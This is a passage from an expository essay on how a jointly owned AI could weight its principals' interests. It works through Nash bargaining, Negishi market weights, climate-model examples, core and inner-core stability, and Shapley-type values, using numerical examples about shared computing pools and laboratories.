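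The usual reply is that principals who can walk away will not accept less. Critch argues that if the parties would rather have separate systems, a jointly owned one will never exist, so the question of whose values it ought to serve is moot.

The reply is correct about the minimum each principal must receive, but it doesn't justify the weights in the table. Alice will refuse anything below 0.4, but the original Nash deal already gave her 0.577, so she would have had no reason to leave. The rise to 0.726 depends on a further claim, that someone with less to lose from a breakdown can hold out for more. Equally skilled negotiators may well behave this way, but that doesn't show that Alice deserves more. The claim is also open to doubt, since her threat to leave for 0.4 is hard to believe if staying would bring her 0.577. Principals who dislike rewarding leverage could set the weights on other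 grounds and then check that everyone does better than their fallback.

Threats to do harm are a more serious problem. Nash's original model excluded them, but he allowed for them in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), where each side first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and those threats determine the disagreement point. Suppose Alice has no machine to rent but could leak Bob's data, which would hurt him as much as half a year of machine time would help him. The disagreement point becomes (0, −0.5), and Nash's rule raises her share of the year from a third to a half. Even if carrying out the threat would lower her own utility by 0.1, she would still get about 46%.

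Here the reply about walking away fails altogether, because Alice has only made Bob's alternative worse without improving her own. A rule that rewards this also encourages states and firms to acquire the means to do harm before negotiations begin. The principals could agree to define the disagreement point as what each could achieve alone without attacking the other, but a party with a credible threat might reject that definition.

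Some threats will also be carried out and cause real damage. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies one way to limit this damage when AI agents bargain for people. The agent adopts an additional goal, such as preventing some harmless event, and responds to threats against it as it would to threats against its principal's real interests. A threatener then has no reason to prefer the harmful threat, and if talks break down, only the harmless event occurs. The bargaining positions stay the same, so whoever could extract concessions before still can.

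### Is the bargain fair?

The Nash solution has an ethical interpretation apart from bargaining. *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2019) credits the economist Lloyd Shapley with showing that the Nash solution is the only one that, under some rescaling of the utilities, maximises both their sum and the smaller of the two. Maximising the sum is the utilitarian aim, which the economist Francis Edgeworth defended. Maximising the smaller utility is usually associated with Rawls, although his principle concerned basic goods such as income and liberties, not utility (*Economics and Economic Justice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004).

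Nash's proof already rescales the utilities so that the solution is at (1, 1), where the gains are equal and their sum is as large as possible. The rescaling uses each person's gain at the solution as the unit for that person's utility, so Alice's gain of 0.577 and Bob's of 0.667 both become 1. This is no evidence that the deal does them equal good. If the original scales were comparable, the Nash point would be a compromise. Rachmilevitch shows that for two people it always lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian points. Here, Alice's utility is 0.5 at the utilitarian point, 0.577 at the Nash point and 0.618 at the egalitarian point.

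Yaari and Bar-Hillel tested such rules against people's judgments. They asked respondents to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith, who wanted them only for a vitamin. Jones could get 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith could get 50 from either fruit. If both get nothing when they fail to agree, Nash's rule gives Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados. Only 2% of 163 respondents chose that division. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith everything else, and 82% chose that.

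When Yaari and Bar-Hillel cut Smith's yield from 50 milligrams to 20, both rules gave the same division as before, because the change only rescaled Smith's utility. But respondents' choices shifted, and 82% of a new group of 146 gave Jones only 4 grapefruit, so that both men would absorb the same amount of the vitamin. Scale invariance protects Alice and Bob from arbitrary units, but here it made the rules insensitive to a difference in need that most respondents thought important.

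Yaari and Bar-Hillel then kept the same numbers but used them to describe tastes, measured by what each man would pay for the fruit. With Smith at the lower figure, only 6% of respondents chose the division that 82% had chosen when the numbers described vitamins, and 47% gave Jones all the grapefruit, as Nash's rule does. A utility function can be the same whether it represents a need or a taste, so an AI that calculates its weights only from utilities and fallbacks would have to treat the two cases alike.

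## What weights would reproduce a market outcome?

An AI could take its weights from a hypothetical market instead of a negotiation. If the principals own things of value, such as chips or data, the AI could aim for the outcome they would have reached by trading them. Under certain conditions, a competitive market outcome is Pareto-optimal, so it maximises some weighted sum of the principals' utilities. Negishi's *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960) showed that each person's weight in this sum is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from one more dollar.

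### One pool, two owners

A large firm owns 90% of a pool of computing power and a small firm owns the other 10%. They hand the whole pool to a shared AI. Each firm's utility is the natural logarithm of the computing power it gets, so a 1% increase always adds the same amount to its score, however much it already has. If the large firm's weight is w and the small firm's is 1 − w, the AI gives the large firm the share s that maximises

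w · log s + (1 − w) · log(1 − s).

The slope w/s − (1 − w)/(1 − s) is zero at the peak, so s = w and each firm's share equals its weight. Equal weights split the pool in half, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 leave each firm with what it owned.

The slope of log s is 1/s, so a little more computing power raises the large firm's utility at a rate of 1/0.9 and the small firm's at 1/0.1. The Negishi weights are the inverses of these rates, 0.9 and 0.1. A market would also leave the holdings unchanged, because with only one good the firms have nothing to trade it for.

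### Why the weights are inverse

With several goods, the result follows from comparing a shopper with a planner. A shopper i faces a price p_j for each good j. At the best bundle the shopper can afford, one more dollar adds the same utility whichever good it buys, since otherwise moving a dollar from one good to another would help. If μ_i is that extra utility per dollar, then

(marginal utility of good j to person i) = μ_i · p_j.

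The planner, in this case the AI, ignores incomes and is limited only by the total amount of each good. When the weighted sum is as high as possible, one more unit of good j adds the same weighted utility whoever receives it. If q_j is that common value, then

w_i · (marginal utility of good j to person i) = q_j.

Setting w_i = 1/μ_i makes the market allocation satisfy the planner's condition, with the market prices as the values q_j. If everyone's marginal utility never rises as they get more, this condition guarantees a maximum. When someone buys none of a good, the equalities become inequalities, which Negishi's proof allows for.

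DeLong (2003), in *The Market's Social Welfare Function*, gets the same answer by imagining a tiny transfer of one good between two people. If the transfer raised the weighted sum, the market allocation would not maximize it, so the weights must make one person's gain cancel the other's loss.

As under Nash's rule, doubling a firm's utility scores halves its weight and leaves the allocation unchanged.

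### Finding weights that balance the budgets

Marginal utilities depend on the final allocation, so the weights are usually unknown at the start. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes a four-step search for them: guess some weights, calculate how far each person is from their budget, adjust the weights to bring everyone closer, and repeat.

Suppose the pool has 100 chips for training models and 100 chips for serving them to customers. The large firm owns 90 of each, and the small firm owns 10 of each. The large firm cares equally about both uses, so its utility is half the logarithm of its training chips plus half the logarithm of its serving chips. The small firm mostly wants to train, so the coefficients in its utility are 0.8 for training and 0.2 for serving.

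With equal weights, the AI gives the small firm chips worth half the pool at the planner's prices, although the firm owns only a tenth. Cutting the firm's weight to 0.1 balances both budgets at once, because a tenth of each kind of chip is worth a tenth of the pool at any prices. If the firm owned 20 serving chips instead of 10, its wealth would depend on the prices, which change with the weights. The search would then move the firm's weight from 0.5 to 0.135 before settling at about 0.146.

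The table below again uses holdings of 90 and 10. Its last two columns show, for each firm, the bundle with equal numbers of each chip that would give it the same utility.

| Allocation | Large firm: training, serving | Small firm: training, serving | Large firm: as good as | Small firm: as good as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 90, 90 | 10, 10 | 90 of each | 10 of each |
| Negishi weights | 84.9, 95.7 | 15.1, 4.3 | 90.2 of each | 11.7 of each |
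| Equal weights | 38.5, 71.4 | 61.5, 28.6 | 52.4 of each | 52.8 of each |

An AI with Negishi weights gives each principal the bundle it would have bought in the market with its endowment, meaning what it owned at the start. Neither firm does worse than it would without trade, since each could always keep its own chips. Competitive outcomes also belong to the inner core, which the next section covers.

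Most of the gain goes to the small firm, because the large firm owns so much of both kinds of chip that market prices stay close to the rate at which it would already swap one for the other. If each firm would keep its own chips when no deal is reached, Nash's bargaining rule would give the large firm more of the gain and set the small firm's weight at about 0.093.

Negishi used the weights to prove that an equilibrium exists. The gaps between each person's wealth and spending add up to zero, so if one person's bundle costs more than they own, someone else's must cost less. Negishi's adjustment rule stops only at weights for which all these gaps have the same sign, and since they add up to zero, each gap must then be zero. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such weights exist, but not that repeated adjustment will always find them.

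### What the result needs

DeLong lists the main conditions as no externalities (uncompensated side effects on others), no increasing returns to scale, no market power and adequate information about the goods. Several of these could easily fail to hold for a shared AI. Returns may be increasing, because half the chips needed for a large training run may be worth much less than half the run. A firm that owns 90% of the chips has market power, and in a real trade it would probably demand better terms than the competitive price. The AI can still calculate the competitive outcome, but the large firm may see no reason to accept it.

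Markets must also be complete, so that people can trade everything that matters to them, including future goods and insurance. Complete markets would let principals bet on their disagreements about the future, which shifts wealth between them, as a later section explains. Anagnostopoulos, Carceles-Poveda and Tauman (2018), in *Value Preserving Welfare Weights for Social Optimization Problems*, extend Negishi's idea to economies where some trades are impossible. They choose weights so that the value of what each person receives is proportional to what that person's endowment adds to the weighted total. In a complete, frictionless market, these are the Negishi weights.

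### Negishi weights in climate economics

Economists have used these weights since the 1990s in models that link the world economy to the climate. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, names RICE, MERGE, REMIND and WITCH as well-known examples. Each model divides the world into regions and computes the emissions cuts that maximise the regions' combined welfare over time.

These models assume that an extra dollar adds less to welfare the richer its recipient is. With equal weights and no limit on transfers, the best policy would move income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes were equal, whatever happened to the climate. Stanton quotes one group of modellers who feared that climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Negishi weights remove the welfare gain from such transfers by making an extra dollar count the same in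 every region.

Stanton writes that the weights "freeze the current distribution of income between world regions". The resulting policy is optimal only if redistribution is impossible, and Stanton suspects that many of the officials and campaigners who use the results don't know this. Stanton also finds the models inconsistent because they value a dollar more in a poor decade than in a rich one, which favours the present over a richer future, but don't apply the same principle to poor and rich regions. Stanton would accept several remedies, such as publishing results with and without the weights or maximising money throughout.

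Negishi gave each person one weight for all time, but RICE recalculates the weights in every period so that no region ever transfers anything to another. Suppose the small firm owns 10% of a pool of computing power this year and will own 50% next year. Recalculated weights would give the firms those same shares. If they value the two years equally, both would be better off if the large firm had 70% and the small firm 30% in both years. For the large firm, 90% followed by 50% is only as good as 67% in both years, and for the small firm, 10% followed by 50% is only as good as 22% in both. In a complete market, the small firm would borrow computing power now and repay it later, and its fixed Negishi weight would be 0.3. Lang cites work showing that RICE's changing weights distort regions' choices between present and future in this way, so the result is not Pareto-optimal.

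Lang sets out two main arguments in defence of the weights. One is that the model only simulates a market and makes no ethical claim. William Nordhaus, who developed RICE, wrote that if the distribution of endowments is unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties". This is a fair defence of a forecast, but it fails once somebody uses the result as advice. An AI's designers cannot use this defence, because the AI's objective always determines what it does.

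The other argument is that governments can pursue efficiency first and correct the distribution separately, through transfers. Lang replies that the efficient level of emissions cuts depends on who is rich, and that large transfers rarely happen. Abbott and Fenichel defended the weights in the title of their 2014 paper, *Following the golden rule: Negishi welfare weights without apology*, but Lang cites them, along with Stanton, for the complaint that modellers seldom discuss the ethics of the weights openly.

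Lang then measured how much the weights matter in a 12-region version of RICE. The Negishi weight of the United States in 2025 is roughly 70 times Africa's. Lang compared Negishi weights with weighting everyone's welfare equally, while still ruling out transfers between regions. If all regions must have the same carbon price, equal weights raise the best price for 2025 from $25 to $29 per ton of carbon dioxide. If prices may differ, the best ones range from $5 in Africa to $338 in the United States, and total emissions are 21% lower than under Negishi weights.

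In Lang's two-region theory, equal weighting raises the common price only if the poorer region wants a higher price than the richer one. In the simulations, Africa wants a higher price because it suffers the most damage relative to its economy and its population is growing fastest. The simulation results come from a single model, and other models might give different ones.

When actions have side effects, the market outcome and the weights that reproduce it depend on who holds the property rights, as Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026) show in *Coase Meets Negishi*. If countries have a right to a stable climate, polluters must pay for the harm they do. If countries have a right to pollute, those who benefit from emissions cuts must pay for them. Each rule gives its own weights and its own efficient outcome, and the two differ only in who bears the costs. Ordinary Negishi weights implicitly mix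 the two kinds of right. Similarly, if the small firm's training runs slowed the large firm's service, knowing who owns which chips would not tell the AI whether the small firm should pay for the slowdown or the large firm should pay to prevent it.

Negishi weights can also enter a decision without anyone choosing them. *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change* (Bressler and Heal, 2022) shows that standard cost-benefit analysis, which adds up what people would pay in ordinary dollars, is equivalent to maximising a Negishi-weighted sum. In 1995 a draft chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued deaths in developed countries at ten times deaths in developing ones, and India's environment minister called the approach "absurd and discriminatory". Bressler and Heal think that valuing safety by willingness to pay can be reasonable when the people who benefit also bear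 the cost, or when someone compensates the losers. Neither condition holds when emissions in the United States cause deaths in Niger decades later. By the same reasoning, an AI that gave its time to whichever user would pay most for it would be using Negishi weights, even if its designers had not chosen them.

### One dollar, one vote

Lang interprets these weights as voting rules. Under some simplifying assumptions about damages and costs, the Negishi carbon price is the average of the regions' preferred prices, weighted by wealth. Weighting individuals equally gives roughly the average weighted by population. Lang calls the first rule "one dollar, one vote" and the second "one person, one vote". If the principals are countries, a third rule would give each country the same weight, so a citizen of a small country would count for more than a citizen of a large one.

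Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, draw the same contrast. They point out that the market does not create the inequality in the weights. With only one good, as in the first version of the computing pool, no trade takes place and the weights reflect who owned what. The case for Negishi weights therefore depends on whether the principals deserve their endowments. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues treat the two rules as opposite extremes, where market weights could be just if people deserve all their initial advantages and equal weights are easier to justify if those advantages are all luck. A firm that built its computing pool through good engineering has a better claim to a weight of 0.9 than one that got its chips through a political favour, but the formula gives both the same weight.

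"One person, one vote" needs a common scale for utility, and Argenziano and Gilboa take theirs from Edgeworth. The scale is based on the *just noticeable difference*, the smallest change that a person reliably notices. Someone may be unable to taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but can taste a spoonful. Edgeworth proposed counting each just noticeable difference equally, whoever experiences it. A person's weight is then the inverse of the size of their just noticeable difference on their utility scale.

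Argenziano and Gilboa derive these weights by requiring that, when two options differ only in what one person receives, the group strictly prefers one option exactly when that person can tell it is better. A barely noticeable improvement for anyone therefore counts as a barely noticeable improvement for the group, which determines how much one person's gains count relative to another's.

If both firms notice changes of 1% or more in their computing power, their Edgeworth weights are equal and the pool splits in half, no matter who owned it. If the large firm notices only changes of 2% or more, its weight is about half the small firm's and it gets a third of the pool.

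The proposal is intuitively appealing in one of Argenziano and Gilboa's examples, where a professor who uses a wheelchair and one who walks easily both want the parking space nearest their office. Three steps on the way from another space are a serious obstacle to the first and hardly noticeable to the second. But they also describe a wine expert who can detect many differences between two bottles that a novice cannot tell apart. Edgeworth's rule gives the expert the better bottle, even though the expert has probably already had more than their share of good wine.

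Argenziano and Gilboa argue that the weights are hard to manipulate because people cannot easily pretend to notice differences they don't. This argument is less convincing for organisations. They mention that a kitchen scale would let a coffee drinker detect differences too small to taste. A firm detects differences only through its instruments, so it could raise its weight in the AI's objective just by buying a more precise meter.

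## What weights keep every coalition of principals in the shared project?

Alice and Bob can each walk away from a deal, so a bargain between them only has to leave each of them better off than they would be alone. With three or more principals, some can also leave together. Two members of a consortium might prefer to share their own machine, even though neither could afford one alone. Nash's formula for the weights doesn't rule this out, because it depends only on the disagreement point, not on what smaller groups could do.

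Game theorists call any group of principals a *coalition*, including a single principal or all of them together. The *core* is the set of outcomes where no coalition could make all its members better off by leaving and acting on its own. Weights keep everyone in the project if they lead the AI to an outcome in the core.

### Three laboratories

Three laboratories, numbered 1, 2 and 3, share an AI. Together they can reach any utilities whose squares add up to 3, such as 1 each. Any two of them could leave and reach utilities whose squares add up to 1.5, such as about 0.87 each. A laboratory on its own gets 0.

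The frontier is part of a sphere, and a sphere's tangent plane is perpendicular to the radius at the point where they meet. The AI therefore gives the laboratories utilities in proportion to their weights. With weights (k, 1, 1), laboratory 1 gets k√3/√(k² + 2) and each of the others gets √3/√(k² + 2). The squares of the utilities of laboratories 2 and 3 add up to 6/(k² + 2). If this sum is less than 1.5, which happens when k is above √2 (about 1.41), they can both do better by leaving together.

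| Weights | Utilities | Squares of laboratories 2 and 3, added | Do laboratories 2 and 3 leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | No |
| (1.2, 1, 1) | 1.12, 0.93, 0.93 | 1.74 | No |
| (1.41, 1, 1) | 1.22, 0.87, 0.87 | 1.5 | No, but they would gain nothing by staying |
| (2, 1, 1) | 1.41, 0.71, 0.71 | 1 | Yes |

At weights of (2, 1, 1), laboratories 2 and 3 get 0.71 each, but they would get 0.87 each if they left the project and shared a machine of their own. Laboratory 1 would then get nothing, so it has good reason to accept a smaller weight.

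When the weights are unequal, a pair stays only if the third laboratory's squared utility is at most half the total. Utilities are proportional to weights, so the square of each laboratory's weight must not exceed the sum of the squares of the other two. Weights of 3, 4 and 5 just pass this test, and weights of 3, 4 and 6 fail it.

The test gives a weak principal little protection. If laboratory 1 has a weight of 0, it gets nothing and the others get 1.22 each. Laboratory 1 would like to leave with laboratory 2, but laboratory 2 already gets as much as it could in any pair. This outcome is in the core, so being in the core is no evidence that a set of weights is fair.

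Sometimes no weights work. If any two of the three laboratories could reach squares adding up to 2.1 on their own, each pair would need at least that much to stay, for a total of 6.3 across the three pairs. But each laboratory belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' sums always add up to twice the overall total of 3, or 6. The core is then empty, and whatever weights the AI uses, two of the laboratories will want to leave.

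The example also treats what a pair could achieve as a fixed amount. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines a coalition's worth as what it can secure whatever everyone else does, and warns that this can be too pessimistic if the others could hurt the coalition only by badly harming themselves. The stable weights therefore depend on what the principals believe a departing coalition could achieve. If laboratory 1 could cut the other two laboratories' sum of squares from 1.5 to 1 after they left, its highest stable weight would rise from 1.41 to 2. Laboratories 2 and 3 would then accept weights of (2, 1, 1) if they believed the threat, but would leave if they thought laboratory 1 was bluffing. A state that could start an arms race after a failed agreement is in a similar position to laboratory 1.

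### Exchange rates between utilities

A coalition might have a plan that gives its members more in total than the shared project does but leaves one of them worse off. Suppose laboratories 2 and 3 could also leave to run a joint project worth 1.6 to laboratory 2 and 0.6 to laboratory 3. With equal weights, the shared AI gives each of them 1, so laboratory 3 refuses to leave and the outcome stays in the core. But if laboratory 2 could transfer 0.5 units of utility to laboratory 3, each would have 1.1 and both would leave.

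The *lambda-transfer game* tests whether a set of weights keeps every coalition of principals in the shared project. It is named after the Greek letter λ, the usual symbol for the exchange rates between the principals' utilities. The test has three steps.

1. Fix a rate λ_i for each principal i.
2. For each coalition S, find the highest weighted total it could reach alone, v_λ(S) = max Σ λ_i·u_i, where the sum runs over the members of S.
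3. Compare this with the weighted total that its members get from the shared AI. If the shared AI gives them less, they could leave, divide their own total at the fixed rates, and all be better off.

An outcome belongs to the *inner core* if the whole group can achieve it and it passes this test for some set of rates. Brangewitz and Gamp quote the economist Cheng-Zhong Qin's analogy, in which each player is a country, each player's utility is an amount of that country's currency, and the ratios of the λs are exchange rates. The transfers at these rates are imaginary. Myerson points out in *Fictitious-Transfer Solutions in Cooperative Game Theory* that imagining them lets economists extend any solution designed for people who can exchange utility freely to people who cannot.

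The whole group is one of the coalitions in the test, so an outcome can pass only if no other feasible outcome has a higher weighted total at the same rates. The rates must therefore be priority weights that would lead the AI to choose that outcome. In the original example, equal weights give laboratories 2 and 3 a total of 2, more than the 1.73 they would get by leaving. Weights of (2, 1, 1) give them only 1.41, so they leave, as before. With the extra project, they could get 2.2 by leaving, so equal weights fail the test even though their outcome is in the core.

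Every inner core outcome is also in the core, since a plan that is better for every member of a coalition also raises the coalition's weighted total. In the original example, without the extra project, the only difference between the two sets is that the inner core excludes weights of zero. If a laboratory's weight were zero, it could gain any amount of utility without changing the weighted total, so it could always claim to do better alone. Qin proved that the weights supporting an inner core outcome are always positive if the feasible sets are convex and bounded above.

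A shared AI has to pass the stricter test if its principals can compensate each other. Firms can pay each other in cash, so a group of them might break away even if one member would get most of the profit, because that member could pay the others. Two ministries with fixed budgets may have no way to do this, so the ordinary core is probably enough for them.

Qin also connected the inner core to markets. A market represents a set of principals if, by pooling and trading their goods and using their own means of production, every coalition in it could reach exactly the utilities available to that coalition in the original problem. For any problem that some market represents, Qin proved two things:

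- One such market has the entire inner core as its competitive outcomes.
- For each point in the inner core, another such market has that point as its only competitive outcome.

The three laboratories meet the conditions for such a market to exist. But this result gives no reason to prefer one point in the inner core to another, because the proof constructs a different market for each point. The market weights in the previous section depended on who owned which chips, and choosing a point here would require equivalent facts.

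### When only the full group gains

Brangewitz and Gamp studied the case where smaller coalitions can do nothing useful, so the principals either all agree or all get their disagreement utilities of 0. Two principals who need each other are always in this position, and a larger group could be if the AI needed every member's data. Brangewitz and Gamp proved that the inner core then consists of exactly the asymmetric Nash solutions, one for each set of positive bargaining powers.

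The proof uses the link between weights and bargaining powers from the section on bargaining. A Nash solution maximises a weighted sum, so the whole group cannot improve on it at those rates, and smaller coalitions can achieve nothing on their own. Reversing the calculation turns the weights of any inner core outcome into the bargaining powers that make it a Nash solution. For example, if no pair of laboratories could achieve anything, weights of (2, 1, 1) would be stable and correspond to bargaining powers of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

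The theorem requires every point in the underlying set of agreements to give every principal more than 0. Without this condition, every asymmetric Nash solution is still in the inner core, but the inner core can also contain other points. For example, Alice and Bob's feasible set includes (1, 0), where Alice has the machine all year. This point maximises the weighted sum for weights of 2 and 1, and Bob can get no more than 0 by leaving, so it is in the inner core. But no asymmetric Nash solution selects it, because the product of the gains there is zero.

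When only the full group can gain, any positive bargaining powers give stable weights, so the principals have to choose among them in some other way. The limit of 1.41 in the three-laboratory example came entirely from what laboratories 2 and 3 could do without laboratory 1.

### Shapley's value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that uses what every coalition could do and usually narrows the choice to a few outcomes. It starts with principals who can exchange utility freely, so a single number v(S), the coalition's worth, describes what each coalition S can achieve. The principals join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which they raise the worth of the coalition already there. A principal's *Shapley value* is the average of these amounts over all possible orders of joining.

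Shapley illustrated this with gloves. One person has a right glove and two others each have a left glove. A pair sells for $1, and a single glove is worthless. The right-glove owner adds $1 unless they arrive first, so their value is 2/3. Each left-glove owner adds $1 only by arriving second, after the right-glove owner. That happens in one of the six possible orders, so each has a value of 1/6.

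Hart's *Classical Cooperative Theory II* lists the four conditions that together uniquely determine this rule. The players' values add up to what the whole group can achieve, interchangeable players get the same amount, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and a player's value in two games added together is the sum of that player's values in each.

Most principals of a shared AI cannot exchange utility one for one. Shapley therefore applied the rule to the lambda-transfer game. The task is to find weights for which each principal's weighted utility equals their Shapley value in that game:

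λ_i·u_i = φ_i(v_λ) for every principal i,

where φ_i is the Shapley value and the utilities u_i must be achievable without any transfers. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, describes the result as an outcome that is both equitable and efficient under the same scaling of the utilities. With two principals who get 0 if they disagree, the Shapley values are equal, so λ_1·u_1 = λ_2·u_2. This is Nash's formula with equal bargaining power.

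With the three laboratories, the rule gives equal weights, because their positions are identical. A more interesting case is one in which laboratories 2 and 3 can achieve nothing without laboratory 1, perhaps because it owns the only data centre. The other coalitions can do the same as before. With weights (k, 1, 1), the worths are

- v(all three) = √3·√(k² + 2),
- v(1 and 2) = v(1 and 3) = √1.5·√(k² + 1),
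- v(2 and 3) = 0, and 0 for each laboratory alone.

Laboratory 1 adds nothing if it arrives first, v(1 and 2) if it arrives second, and v(all three) if it arrives last. Each happens a third of the time, so its Shapley value is a third of the sum of v(1 and 2) and v(all three). Laboratories 2 and 3 split the rest of v(all three) equally.

| k | Laboratory 1's weighted utility | Laboratory 1's Shapley value |
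|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 1.53 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 2.33 |

With equal weights, laboratory 1's Shapley value is higher than its utility. Giving each laboratory its Shapley value would require utilities of 1.58, 0.71 and 0.71, but their squares add up to 3.5, which is more than the laboratories can achieve. With k = 2, the AI gives laboratory 1 too much, so the right k is between 1 and 2. Setting the two columns equal and writing s for k² gives 7s² − 19s + 6 = 0. The root in that range is s ≈ 2.35, so the weights are about (1.53, 1, 1) and the utilities are about 1.27, 0.83 and 0.83.

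The core alone would not have singled out these weights, because once laboratories 2 and 3 have no alternative to the shared project, laboratory 1 can have any weight, however large, without driving them away. Shapley's rule gives laboratories 2 and 3 more than the core guarantees them because laboratory 1 also needs them. In the original example, where laboratories 2 and 3 could leave together, a weight of 1.53 for laboratory 1 would have been too high to keep them in the project.

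### Where the value and the core disagree

A Shapley value can fall outside the core, as it does for the glove owners. The right glove's owner and one left glove's owner have Shapley values that add up to 5/6 of a dollar, but they could leave and sell their pair for $1. The only core outcome gives the right glove's owner the whole dollar, because competition between the left gloves' owners drives the price of a left glove to zero.

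Shapley thought it reasonable that his value gives the left-glove owners more than the core does, because people on the crowded side of a market can collude. If the two left-glove owners agreed to sell only as a team, they would be one seller facing one buyer, and an even split would give each of them a quarter of the dollar. The core leaves this out because it is defined only by whether a coalition could do better by leaving, not by how its members might negotiate if they stayed.

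In 1980 Alvin Roth and Wayne Shafer each published an example meant to show that the lambda-transfer value can be unreasonable. In Roth's example, a principal working alone gets 0. Principals 1 and 2 can get 1/2 each by working together. If one of them works with principal 3 instead, principal 3 gets 1 − p and the other gets p, where p is less than 1/2. All three together can only choose one of these arrangements or a lottery over them.

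Principals 1 and 2 each do best by working together, and they don't need anyone else's agreement, so the only core outcome is (1/2, 1/2, 0). But with equal weights, every pair has a weighted total of 1, and so does the whole group. The lambda-transfer game is therefore symmetric, and its value gives each principal 1/3. A suitable lottery over the three pairs achieves this without transfers, so (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is a lambda-transfer value of the original problem.

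Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, replied that principals 1 and 2 cannot be sure of each other. If principal 1 refuses an offer from principal 3, principal 3 can turn to principal 2, and if principal 2 accepts, principal 1 gets nothing. Fear of this could lead either principal 1 or principal 2 to settle with principal 3, so the final outcome is less certain than it looks. Roth (1986), in a note also titled *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, rejected this defence.

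The defence is much weaker when p is small. If p is 0.4, principal 1 should refuse the offer only if the chance that principal 2 will also hold out is at least 80%. If p is 0.1, a 20% chance is enough, and principal 2 has just as little reason to accept. Yet the value gives each principal 1/3 in both cases. When p is 0.1, fear of exclusion cannot explain why principal 3 should get a third, because it has so little to offer.

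Aumann (1983) gives another answer in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, which treats the value as a reasonable compromise that an arbitrator might propose in view of everyone's alternatives, not as an outcome that is stable in itself. This is a fair description of the value's purpose, but a consortium needs a stable outcome. If an arbitrator recommended 1/3 each, principals 1 and 2 could still leave. Any weights that give principal 3 less than the other two lead the AI to the core outcome instead.

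Shafer's example, which Scafuri and Yannelis (1984) describe in *Non-Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations*, concerns the ownership of two goods. These could be training chips and serving chips, with one laboratory owning a unit of training chips and another a unit of serving chips. In one version, each of these owners gets a utility of 1 from a unit of each kind, but only 0.25 from a unit of one kind alone. A third laboratory owns nothing but can use either kind equally well, and would get 0.5 from a single unit.

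With equal weights, the third laboratory adds 0.25 when it arrives second, because giving it the chips raises the coalition's total, and nothing when it arrives first or last. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/12, and the AI gives it a twelfth of all the chips. The owners get about 0.46 each, although they could get 0.5 each by leaving and sharing their chips. The third laboratory gets its share because it would add value to a project with only one owner, even though both owners are in this one.

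Scafuri and Yannelis then added a fourth laboratory identical to the third. If the fourth laboratory's weight is positive but below 0.5, no coalition can raise its weighted total by giving that laboratory chips. The laboratory's Shapley value is then 0, and the equations still hold. The third laboratory now gets a twelfth and the fourth gets nothing, although they have the same abilities and neither has chips of its own. Scafuri and Yannelis therefore doubted that the weights properly compare how much outcomes matter to different people. The example also shows that the rule can allow several sets of weights. Aumann saw no harm in this, since judges applying the same laws also reach different verdicts. But an AI needs a single objective, so its principals would have to add a rule, such as treating identical members equally.

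John Harsanyi proposed a different extension of the Shapley value, which gives smaller coalitions more influence. Starting with the smallest, each coalition gives its members amounts that are equal once weighted, on top of what they gained in smaller coalitions. The result counts only if it also maximises the weighted sum for the whole group. In Roth's example with p = 0.1 and equal weights, the principals gain 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 from their pairs. The total of 1.4 is 0.4 more than they can achieve, so each gives up 0.133. The outcome is about (0.467, 0.467, 0.067), and principal 3's share rises with p. Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, worked out Harsanyi's solution for both examples and found that the difficulties "disappear". The results are closer to what most people would expect, but principals 1 and 2 could still get 1/2 each by leaving.

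The conflict between values and the core shrinks as the number of principals grows. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, reports that in large, perfectly competitive economies, where no individual matters much, value outcomes are also competitive outcomes and so lie approximately in the core. An AI shared by millions of similar users may therefore not have to choose between the two, though an AI shared by three states would.

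### When a group controls only its share

The coalitions discussed so far take their own resources and abilities with them when they leave. Members of a club or residents of a city usually cannot do this. They have a claim to part of a common resource, and a group's claim might reasonably be proportional to its size. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) defines the core this way for cities that let residents vote on public spending. A group of s residents out of n may object to a budget only if an s/n share of the money would be enough to make all of them better off. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) applies the same idea to votes over lotteries and divisions of time.

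Maximising the product of everyone's utilities always gives an outcome in this kind of core if utility is proportional to the resources devoted to a plan. To prove this, let z be the plan with the largest product, let z′ be any other plan, and let U_i be the non-negative utility of member i.

1. Move a tiny fraction t of the AI's hours from z to z′. Member i's utility changes by t·(U_i(z′) − U_i(z)), so its logarithm changes by about t·(U_i(z′)/U_i(z) − 1).
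2. The plan z maximises the product, and so also the sum of the logarithms. The changes therefore cannot add up to more than zero, which means that the n ratios U_i(z′)/U_i(z) add up to at most n.
3. Now suppose that s members could all do better by spending their share of the hours on z′. For each of them, (s/n)·U_i(z′) is greater than U_i(z), so the ratio is greater than n/s.
4. The ratios of these s members then add up to more than n, and the other ratios are not negative. This contradicts step 2, so no such group exists.

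Aziz and colleagues prove the result for members who either like or dislike each option, and Fain and colleagues for a wider range of utilities that double when the budget doubles.

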